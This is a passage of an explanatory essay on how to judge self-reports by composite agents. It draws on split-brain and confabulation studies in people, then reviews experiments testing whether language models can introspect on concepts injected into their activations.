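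Under both accounts, the other heads change their output after a removal, so observing that change can't show which account is right. The accounts differ in which parts to look for. A search for parts whose effect grows after a removal could miss a counterweight with γ = −3 and no contribution of its own, because its effect has size 3 in the normal model and disappears when the signal is gone. Varying the strength of a disturbance is therefore more informative than removing a part entirely, wherever the system allows it. In a household, an economist might compare Ben's spending after small and large falls in Anna's income.

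### When a part is a subagent

The size of the effect of removing a part is no evidence either way about whether that part is a subagent. A phone's battery is essential but isn't an agent, while Anna is an agent whose removal from the school run changes nothing.

The investigator can apply Kenton and colleagues' test to the part by changing what its actions achieve and seeing whether it adapts. If a flood closes the school and the teachers take the children to the library, Ben goes to the library. If the child is staying with a friend that afternoon, he doesn't go at all. The investigator can predict both responses by ascribing to Ben the goal of getting the child home and beliefs about where the child is, but can't predict either from a rule such as "drives to the school at three".

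An expert in a trained language model fails this test, as the thermostat did, because it turns one list of numbers into another by a fixed rule. If an engineer rewired the model so that the Java expert's output made Python more likely, the expert would keep producing the same numbers. Saying that it wants to write Java lets us predict no more than saying that it responds to text about Java, so it is a component.

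If two fixed numbers predict how a head responds to every signal strength, attributing goals and beliefs to it adds nothing to the prediction. This is true even of heads that compensate for a missing one, which look more like agents because they seem to protect the right answer. The case for calling such a head a subagent would be stronger if it kept the answer right after many unfamiliar kinds of damage, in ways that no simple rule predicted.

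In a team of language models, the parts are much more likely to pass this test. Suppose one component reviews code to make sure it works, and the investigator disables its usual testing tool. If the reviewer finds another way to run the code, or asks another component to run it, it is behaving as if it had that goal. If it fills in its approval form as usual, it is following a template. The reviewer may have the same goal as the team, since a subagent doesn't have to disagree with the whole. But the investigator should also repeat the test with messages from the coordinating program blocked. If the reviewer no longer adapts without those instructions, the adaptation came from the coordinator, and the investigator should look for an agent there.

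## Judging what people say about the causes of their own behaviour

The part of a composite agent that explains its behaviour may not be the part that caused it. When Ben tells an interviewer why his household sold its car, he can give his own reasons, but if Anna made the decision, he may be guessing at hers without realising it. A confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own states or reasons, produced without access to them.

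The same thing could happen inside one person if the parts of the brain that produce speech have no access to what caused an action. Researchers can rarely check this, because they don't know what information reached which part. Patients whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected are an exception.

### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Patients seemed remarkably normal afterwards, which puzzled the brain researcher Roger Sperry. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he first studied cats and monkeys. He also cut the crossing of their optic nerves so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. This let him train an animal with one eye covered, then test it with the other covered.

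Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues went on to test human patients. Gazzaniga explains in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) how they sent information to one hemisphere at a time. Whatever appears to the left of the point where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever appears to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, but in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. When the researchers flashed a picture on the left, patients said they had seen nothing, yet they could easily point to a matching object.

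Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux then asked how patients would explain actions that the right hemisphere had caused. They showed one patient's left hemisphere a bird's foot and his right hemisphere a snowstorm, and asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the foot, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow. When they asked why he had chosen the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

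The left hemisphere had information about the bird's foot, the chicken and the shovel, but not about the snow. The patient's explanation was the sort a stranger might have given after seeing the same things. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain* gives another example. If researchers send the instruction "Walk" to the right hemisphere, a patient may get up and explain that he is going into the house to get a Coke.

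Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that looks for reasons even when there are none. In one experiment, a light appeared at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. People who tried to work out the sequence predicted the light correctly only 68% of the time, as expected from guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Always guessing "top" would have been right 80% of the time. The right hemisphere used this simpler strategy, while the left searched for a pattern, and patients always had a theory to justify the search.

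These cases show that people can confabulate fluently about their own actions, but the Scientific American article doesn't report how often patients did so instead of admitting they didn't know. The patients also differed. The first three had unusually good language in the right hemisphere, and another, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. Concluding that an interpreter also explains the actions of people whose hemispheres are connected requires a further inference.

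### One mind or two?

These patients can seem like two agents sharing a body. When Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, which at first seemed to count against that description. But when they used "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraping tool instead of a tall building. The hemispheres had taken turns with the drawing hand, so the two words had come together only on the paper. When the researchers showed "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere alone, the left hand drew a rifle, which shows that one hemisphere could combine two words.

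The operation also leaves a lot connected. According to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, the hemispheres still share a brain stem and receive much of the same information about the body's position. Both can start eye movements, but attention can focus on only one place at a time. An emotional picture shown to one hemisphere still affects the other's judgements.

In 2017, the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the idea of two separate minds by reporting that patients with a completely cut corpus callosum could respond to things on either side with either hand. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, finds that patients can report whether something appeared, and where, across the whole visual field, using either hand or words. The review concludes that perception is more divided than responding. It also suggests that when patients in the early studies said they saw "nothing",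 some may have meant that they saw something but couldn't identify or name it. If so, the researchers misunderstood some of the reports that made these patients famous.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that one hemisphere may pass information to the other through the body, which they call cross-cuing. If the right hemisphere turns the eyes towards a flash, for example, the left can detect the movement and the patient can say where the flash was. The hemispheres would then be cooperating like two people watching each other. Pinto, Villa and colleagues still argue for unity in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), claiming that automatic processes are split but conscious ones are not.

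*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a new group of four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three (NR, TJ and LJ) but left about a centimetre at the back in the fourth (BT). The table gives correct answers out of the number of trials. In each pair of rows, the first task needs only one hemisphere and the second needs both.

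| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Show on the same hand where a touch was | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show on the other hand where a touch was | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

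TJ's results for touch are the clearest. When the experimenter touched one of her hands, she could always find the spot with that hand, but with the other hand she did no better than chance. She also gave false reports. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing, although she could locate touches on that hand. When her right hand couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a pattern, she said something was wrong with her eyesight. Her left hand then completed most of the patterns easily.

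Some of the other results are weaker. NR named three of five objects correctly, which the researchers count as a failure because someone guessing among five known objects would do at least that well about 6% of the time. But if NR didn't know which objects to expect, guessing three correctly would be far less likely. BT, whom they count as unimpaired, named four objects, only one more than NR.

Bekir and colleagues, who include Volz and Gazzaniga, conclude that their results support the classic picture and that cross-cuing may explain Pinto's results. Their evidence that much information fails to cross is strong, at least for TJ. However, they never asked patients simply to detect or locate a flash, which is the ability the review describes as unified. Both sides may therefore be right about different kinds of information. Researchers could test cross-cuing by making patients respond before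 an eye or body movement could pass on the answer.

BT's results suggest that an investigator shouldn't assume one part of an agent lacks access to another's information just because the connection between them is weak. The researchers had expected his remaining fibres to carry only visual information, but he also passed the tests of touch and language. His brain may have had time to reorganise, since they first tested him almost six years after surgery, and some patients with similar surgery had shown deficits within the first six months. Likewise, two departments that share only one weekly phone call may know a great deal about each other's work. An investigator has to test what information reaches the part that answers.

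### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that healthy people also lack access to many causes of their behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

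In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word-association test. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cases, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third said that the pairs had probably influenced them. But in some cases nobody reported an influence, and in one case the number who reported it was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

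People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Ninety students watched a film, some of them while a power saw ran outside. The noise didn't lower the average ratings, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

An older experiment by Norman Maier shows both mistakes. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questions. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

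Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour by applying general theories about what causes what. A weight on a cord seems a plausible inspiration for tying a weight to a cord, and a product's quality seems a plausible reason to choose it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, outsiders who share these theories should give the same explanations.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read a job application and judge the applicant. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants then estimated how each fact had affected their judgements. Observers who hadn't read the application estimated how such facts would affect their own. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

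| Judgement | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose estimates correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description of the situation. The same comparison defines privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states more reliably than an outsider could with similar effort.

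### Were the participants wrong about themselves?

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have correctly named a more important cause than the one the researchers varied, since a factor that doubles a response from 10% to 20% can still matter less than other causes. They also acknowledge choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they add that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports.

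Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that they used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application study gave clear evidence that participants had some access to these processes.

The correlations are weak evidence about individuals. Each is based on only five averages, one for each fact about the applicant, so a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, and the true value could be high. Averages also hide differences between people. If spilled coffee bothered one reader and charmed another, both could report their reactions correctly while the average effect was zero. Similarly, some students who watched the film may have been right that the noise lowered their ratings.

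Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the causes of their behaviour accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few tempting alternatives. They cite experiments in which a researcher said "good" whenever participants used a certain kind of word, which made them use it more often. When questioned carefully, the participants who had learned to use such words more often could also say why. In a version that disguised the connection, participants reported no awareness of it. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers also have some idea of how they weigh evidence, but they may be remembering rules they were taught, so their reports should be compared with their guesses about how a colleague weighs evidence.

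Nisbett and Wilson also grant that people have private knowledge of their sensations, plans and focus of attention. A psychology professor who solved Maier's problem described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. He probably did imagine them, but he may have been wrong about what prompted the image. Similarly, Ben is well placed to know that he was worrying about money on the day the household sold its car, but when he says that the worry caused the sale, he is proposing an explanation.

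### Defending a choice one didn't make

In most of these studies, researchers could compare reports with average effects but couldn't show that any particular person was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

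The experiment varied how long people could look (two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked) and how similar the faces were. After excluding two participants who saw how the trick worked, the researchers had 354 switched trials. Participants noticed only 46 switches (13%) at the time. Later interviews, which eventually revealed the trick and let people sort through the photographs, raised the total to at most 26%. Switches between more similar faces were no harder to notice, although unlimited viewing time helped. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch.

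Three raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. The scores didn't differ significantly between real choices and switched ones. Some participants justified the switched face by features that only it had, such as dark hair when they had actually chosen a blonde, so those features can't have caused the choice. Other explanations kept traces of the real choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling.

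The researchers call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was famous but had not led to a research programme. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), an overview by the same group, describes the method as a wedge between a decision and its outcome.

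One objection is that people noticed the switch but were too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled this out. The interviews make this explanation less likely, but they also rely on self-report. The researchers accept that a forced choice immediately after each switch would probably have revealed more detections, but they wanted to study ordinary decisions, in which people have no reason to be on their guard.

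To address another objection, that a choice between strangers' faces matters little, the group secretly swapped jams or teas after shoppers had chosen between them. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours or smells were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss such changes when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

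A participant handed the wrong photograph may trust the experimenter that it is the one they chose, and describe what is attractive in it. They would then be wrong about which face they chose, but sincere in trying to explain the choice. This is still confabulation if they present their reasons as causes of the choice. However, it doesn't show that explanations of unswitched choices are also false, since those participants have the right photograph and may have the right reasons. The experiment shows that an investigator can't use confidence or detail to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

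### Thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (who also described nearly decomposable systems) defended a different kind of report. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised debate over introspection, and quotes Ericsson and Simon's view that verbal reports are "a rich source of data". They held that people can reliably report the thoughts they are attending to while those thoughts are still in short-term memory. The quality of a report therefore depends on what the researcher asks for and when.

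- Saying thoughts aloud as they occur is the safest method. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". The task may take longer if the person has to put images into words, but the steps should stay the same.
- A report immediately after a short task can also be accurate, because the thoughts are still available. After a longer task or a delay, people have to fill gaps by inference.
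- Asking people to explain their thoughts, or to watch for something they would normally ignore, can change how they do the task.
- Steps that have become automatic may leave nothing to report. An experienced driver can say where she is going but not how she keeps the car in its lane.

Ericsson and Simon used this theory to explain Nisbett and Wilson's results. The shoppers had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had no memory of its influence and had to infer why they chose a pair. Nisbett and Wilson had usually asked people about their behaviour within seconds or minutes, so delay alone can't explain the errors. But they accepted that people might do better if researchers interrupted them during a task or trained them to observe their own thoughts.

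The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. People can often report a sequence of thoughts, but they are much less reliable about what caused those thoughts or how much each one mattered. Someone who thinks aloud while choosing stockings may accurately report comparing the weave without knowing that where the stockings were placed affected the choice.

For a household, a message that Ben sent while deciding about the car is usually better evidence than his explanation a year later. If he wrote "the repair will cost 900", an investigator can check that against the garage's bill. The message still shows only what Ben was thinking, so if Anna was deciding at the same time, the investigator needs her messages too.

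### Heterophenomenology

A report needs explaining even if it is false. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett proposed a four-step method for using reports without first deciding whether to believe them. He called it heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from outside.

1. Record what the person says and does, including the question, the timing and any gestures or button presses.
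2. Interpret the record from the intentional stance, as the statements of someone who has beliefs and means to express them.
3. Put together an account of how things seem to that person, without yet judging whether it is true. Dennett compares this to reading a novel. A reader can establish that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that Holmes existed.
4. Explain why the person has these beliefs, using evidence from behaviour and the brain, and find out which of them are true.

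TJ complained about her eyesight when she failed to arrange blocks into patterns. The investigator records both the complaint and the failures, and concludes that TJ believes her eyesight is causing the trouble. This belief is probably false, because she can do the task with her left hand while using the same eyes. A likely explanation is that her speaking left hemisphere is poor at arranging blocks and has no access to the right hemisphere's ability. If so, her report is evidence about what the left hemisphere can and can't know, even though it is wrong about her eyes.

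With a composite agent, the second step includes deciding whose beliefs the report expresses. A press officer's statement may express the board's beliefs, the press officer's own, or a compromise that nobody believes.

Philosophers including Joseph Levine and David Chalmers object that this method leaves out the most important evidence. They argue that a person in pain has the pain as well as a belief about it, and that a science of consciousness should explain the pain. Dennett replies that if people have experiences they don't believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to outsiders. If they believe in experiences they don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. He includes the belief that an experience is impossible to describe among the beliefs to be explained. His critics answer that his reply assumes what he needs to prove, since an experience might exist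 without any belief about it.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that Dennett's method misrepresents how scientists use reports. Researchers often conclude that a brain-damaged patient has no visual experience because the patient says so, which means they aren't neutral about the report. Dennett answers that neutrality is only a starting point. Researchers may come to trust a report after checking it, and they drop it if other evidence counts against it. This answer works well when independent evidence exists, but it is less convincing for experiences that researchers can detect only through other reports.

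This disagreement matters a great deal for theories of consciousness but much less for explaining behaviour. A researcher can test whether the position of the stockings influenced a choice by moving them and seeing what changes, and the answer doesn't depend on what the shopper experienced.

### How much a report should change one's mind

To decide how far to trust a report, an investigator can ask how likely the person would be to give it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. It measures the force of the report:

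odds after the report = odds before it × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

For example, the head office of a chain of shops may cut prices in some branches because of competition and in others because of unsold stock. An investigator who knows the real reasons asks the branch managers why their prices were cut. If 90% of managers say "competition" where it is the reason, and 60% also say so where it isn't, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. If only 10% say so where it isn't, the ratio is 9. The table shows how much an answer of "competition" should change the estimated probability that competition was the reason in another branch.

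| P(report if true) | P(report if false) | Ratio | Probability if it was 50% before | Probability if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the first row, managers almost always say "competition", so the answer is worthless as evidence even though it is often true. Nearly all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them, so their denials can't distinguish those it influenced from the rest. In Maier's experiment, everyone who saw the useless hint said it had helped. They would have said so whether or not it had, so their reports are no evidence that it worked.

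The students who heard the power saw provide a rough upper limit. If the noise affected none of them, and people affected by it would always say so, the ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 65%. In the same study, 27% of students who watched a blurred film wrongly said that the blur had lowered a rating, which gives a ratio of about 3.7 and would raise 50% to 79%. The true ratios could be higher if some of these students were right about themselves.

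Fluency and sincerity alone don't make a report stronger evidence. In the choice-blindness experiment, explanations of switched choices were as detailed and confident as explanations of actual choices, so detail and confidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Sincerity rules out lying but not confabulation, because people who confabulate believe what they say.

A plausible explanation needs extra care because an investigator can easily count its plausibility twice. If people usually sell cars to save money, this should already raise the investigator's estimate that Ben's household sold its car for that reason. Ben may give this explanation only because he also knows why people usually sell cars. His report then adds nothing, just as the participants' accurate reports about intelligence added nothing to the observers' estimates. It adds more if he mentions something he could hardly have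 guessed, such as a particular repair bill, and the investigator finds the bill.

Agreement between parts is also weaker evidence if they have talked to each other. If Anna and Ben independently give the same reason, and each report has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 2.25, which raises a probability of 50% to 69%. If Ben is only repeating what Anna told him, the investigator has just one report and should stay at 60%. It is therefore best to interview the members of a household or firm separately, before they have agreed on a story, and to ask each one about the decisions they took part in.

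## Testing what a language model says about its own internal states

A language model's account of itself may only imitate the accounts that people give. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer described brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, but its training text contains many descriptions of how people write, so it could have produced this one regardless of what happened inside it.

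An investigator with access to a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, can change them and rerun the same conversation to see whether the model's report changes too. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't check their shoppers' reports this way.

### Four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) set four criteria that a model's report must meet to count as introspective. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

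- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to.
- Internality: the influence doesn't run through the model's earlier output. A model may work out from its own strange replies that a user has manipulated it, but anyone else reading those replies could do the same.
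- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own before it reports it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and simply continue with the word it is being pushed towards.

The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown such representations directly. He tests for them indirectly by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. The push towards "love" doesn't by itself favour the answer "yes", so the model needs a further step to get from that push to the answer.

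### Is a causal link enough?

Comșa and Shanahan use a weaker, "lightweight" definition, on which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The elephant poem fails this test, but they accept a case in which Gemini estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Gemini had no direct access to the setting, but correctly inferred that it was low because its recent replies had been consistent and focused. The temperature affected the report through Gemini's own text, so the report would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

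Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their body temperature caused the answer, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means the model must be more reliable about itself than any outsider who uses no more computation and has no special knowledge of the situation.

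Researchers repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its temperature was high or low. All four nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second test, the models were no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than behind each other's.

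The first result shows that these models were judging the style of the text. The second is weaker evidence about privileged access, because accuracy was no better than chance even for a model's own temperature. These reports therefore fail the accuracy requirement, which the lightweight definition also includes.

The dispute is partly about what to call introspection, but an investigator has a practical reason to prefer the stricter test, because asking a model adds no evidence if another model reading the same text can give the same answer. A report that fails the test may still be true and useful. The result also depends on the outsider's tools, since an easy and reliable way to read activations could end a model's privileged access without changing the model. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) adds that privileged access is harder to define precisely for digital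 systems than for people, because digital systems can be replicated.

Researchers may also fail to notice that a model can pass their test without privileged access to its internal states. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced, showed a model some labelled examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model, so the model's success was not good evidence that it could read its own activations. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

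Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, because every computation in a model uses its internal states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold would detect interventions reliably without representing anything about its own states. They conclude that researchers need evidence about how the model produces a report, as well as whether the report is right. This evidence matters for claims about self-awareness, but a reliable detector is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the activations were altered.

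### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment creates an internal state that the investigator knows and the input text doesn't reveal. It works as follows.

1. Extract a direction for a concept such as "dust". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", record the activations at one layer just before it answers, and subtract the average activations for other words.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
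3. On injection trials, add the direction to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. If h is the original list of activations, v the direction and α the strength, the new list is h + αv.
4. On control trials, ask the same question and add nothing.
5. Count a trial as a success only if the model reports an injected thought, names the right concept, reports the thought before writing the concept's name, and stays coherent.

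Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. When it failed, it usually denied noticing anything, sometimes in a reply that the concept had visibly influenced. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, it lost track of the question or wrote nonsense.

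None of the Claude models then on sale gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better. Versions Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text had a detection rate no higher than their false-alarm rate. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show what later models can do.

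A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is good evidence and a "no" is poor evidence, by the likelihood-ratio rule used for human reports. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and the ratio for a correct "yes" is then at least about 7. If all the other injection trials had ended in denials, a denial would have a ratio of 0.8 and would lower a probability of 50% only to 44%.

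The injection might make the model say "yes" to anything, so Lindsey tested it with unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no rise in "yes" answers. Random directions also worked less well, leading the model to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

A model may invent some of the details in an otherwise correct report. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment verified only that the model noticed the injection and named the concept.

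Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the switched photographs in the choice-blindness study. The experimenter asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. If the experimenter had added the direction for that word to the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Adding the direction after the word had no similar effect. The claim therefore depended on the model's earlier internal state, as grounding requires, even though it was false.

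### What does the model notice?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection but couldn't identify the concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, and weren't related in meaning to the injected concept.

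Two further experiments distinguished detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers put the concept's name into the model's earlier reply, correct naming rose more than detection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it named the concept far less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice an effect but infer its cause.

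Their controls also show how easily an injection can produce a false "yes". At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had received one. Even at a layer where this problem was small, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said "yes" more often to the real question than to either of these, so false positives don't explain the whole effect. But models that rarely say "yes" without an injection can still give a false "yes" with one, so their "yes" is weaker evidence than their low false alarm rate suggests.

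Singh and colleagues asked whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

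These results count against treating "I detect an injected thought" as a report specifically about an injection. They don't show that the model has no access to its own states, because an odd prompt makes those states unusual too. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, even if the model detects it as an anomaly, as long as the report meets Lindsey's criteria. An investigator can accept this and still take the report only as evidence that something was unusual.

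### Reports that never reach the answer

A model can also deny that its internal state was changed even when it has information about the change. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, including Jan Kulveit, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on traces the injection had left in its stored activations.

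When the researchers asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. They also decoded the model's intermediate layers as if each were the last. The signal for "yes" appeared well after the injected layers, came close to 100% about five layers from the end, and fell sharply in the last two or three.

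| Study | Model | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, counting only correct concepts | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 54%; correct concept up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32%; correct concept up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, plain question | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
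| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, with document | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 0.8% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured probabilities instead of counting answers.

Wording that works for one model can lower another's accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best when a passage of meaningless text came before a vague question about whether a concept seemed particularly salient. Its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was then 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the document about introspection, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75% to 38%. Researchers who test only one wording could therefore conclude that the same model detects injections well or not at all, depending on the wording they choose.

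Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. With the best prompt, a late layer pointed to "programming" in 99.9% of trials when that concept was injected and to "death" in 89%, but never to "cats" or "bread". This seems to conflict with the finding that models detect a change without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes its concept more likely to come up anyway, so the model could choose it from a list without recognising it, but neither study settles whether this is what happens.

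Zou and colleagues looked for the components that produce such reports. They gave three smaller models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. On average, Qwen3 4B found the right token in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

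False alarms varied much more with the labels. Without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in order, but only 13% when the labels were shuffled digits. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

They found two groups of attention heads with different jobs.

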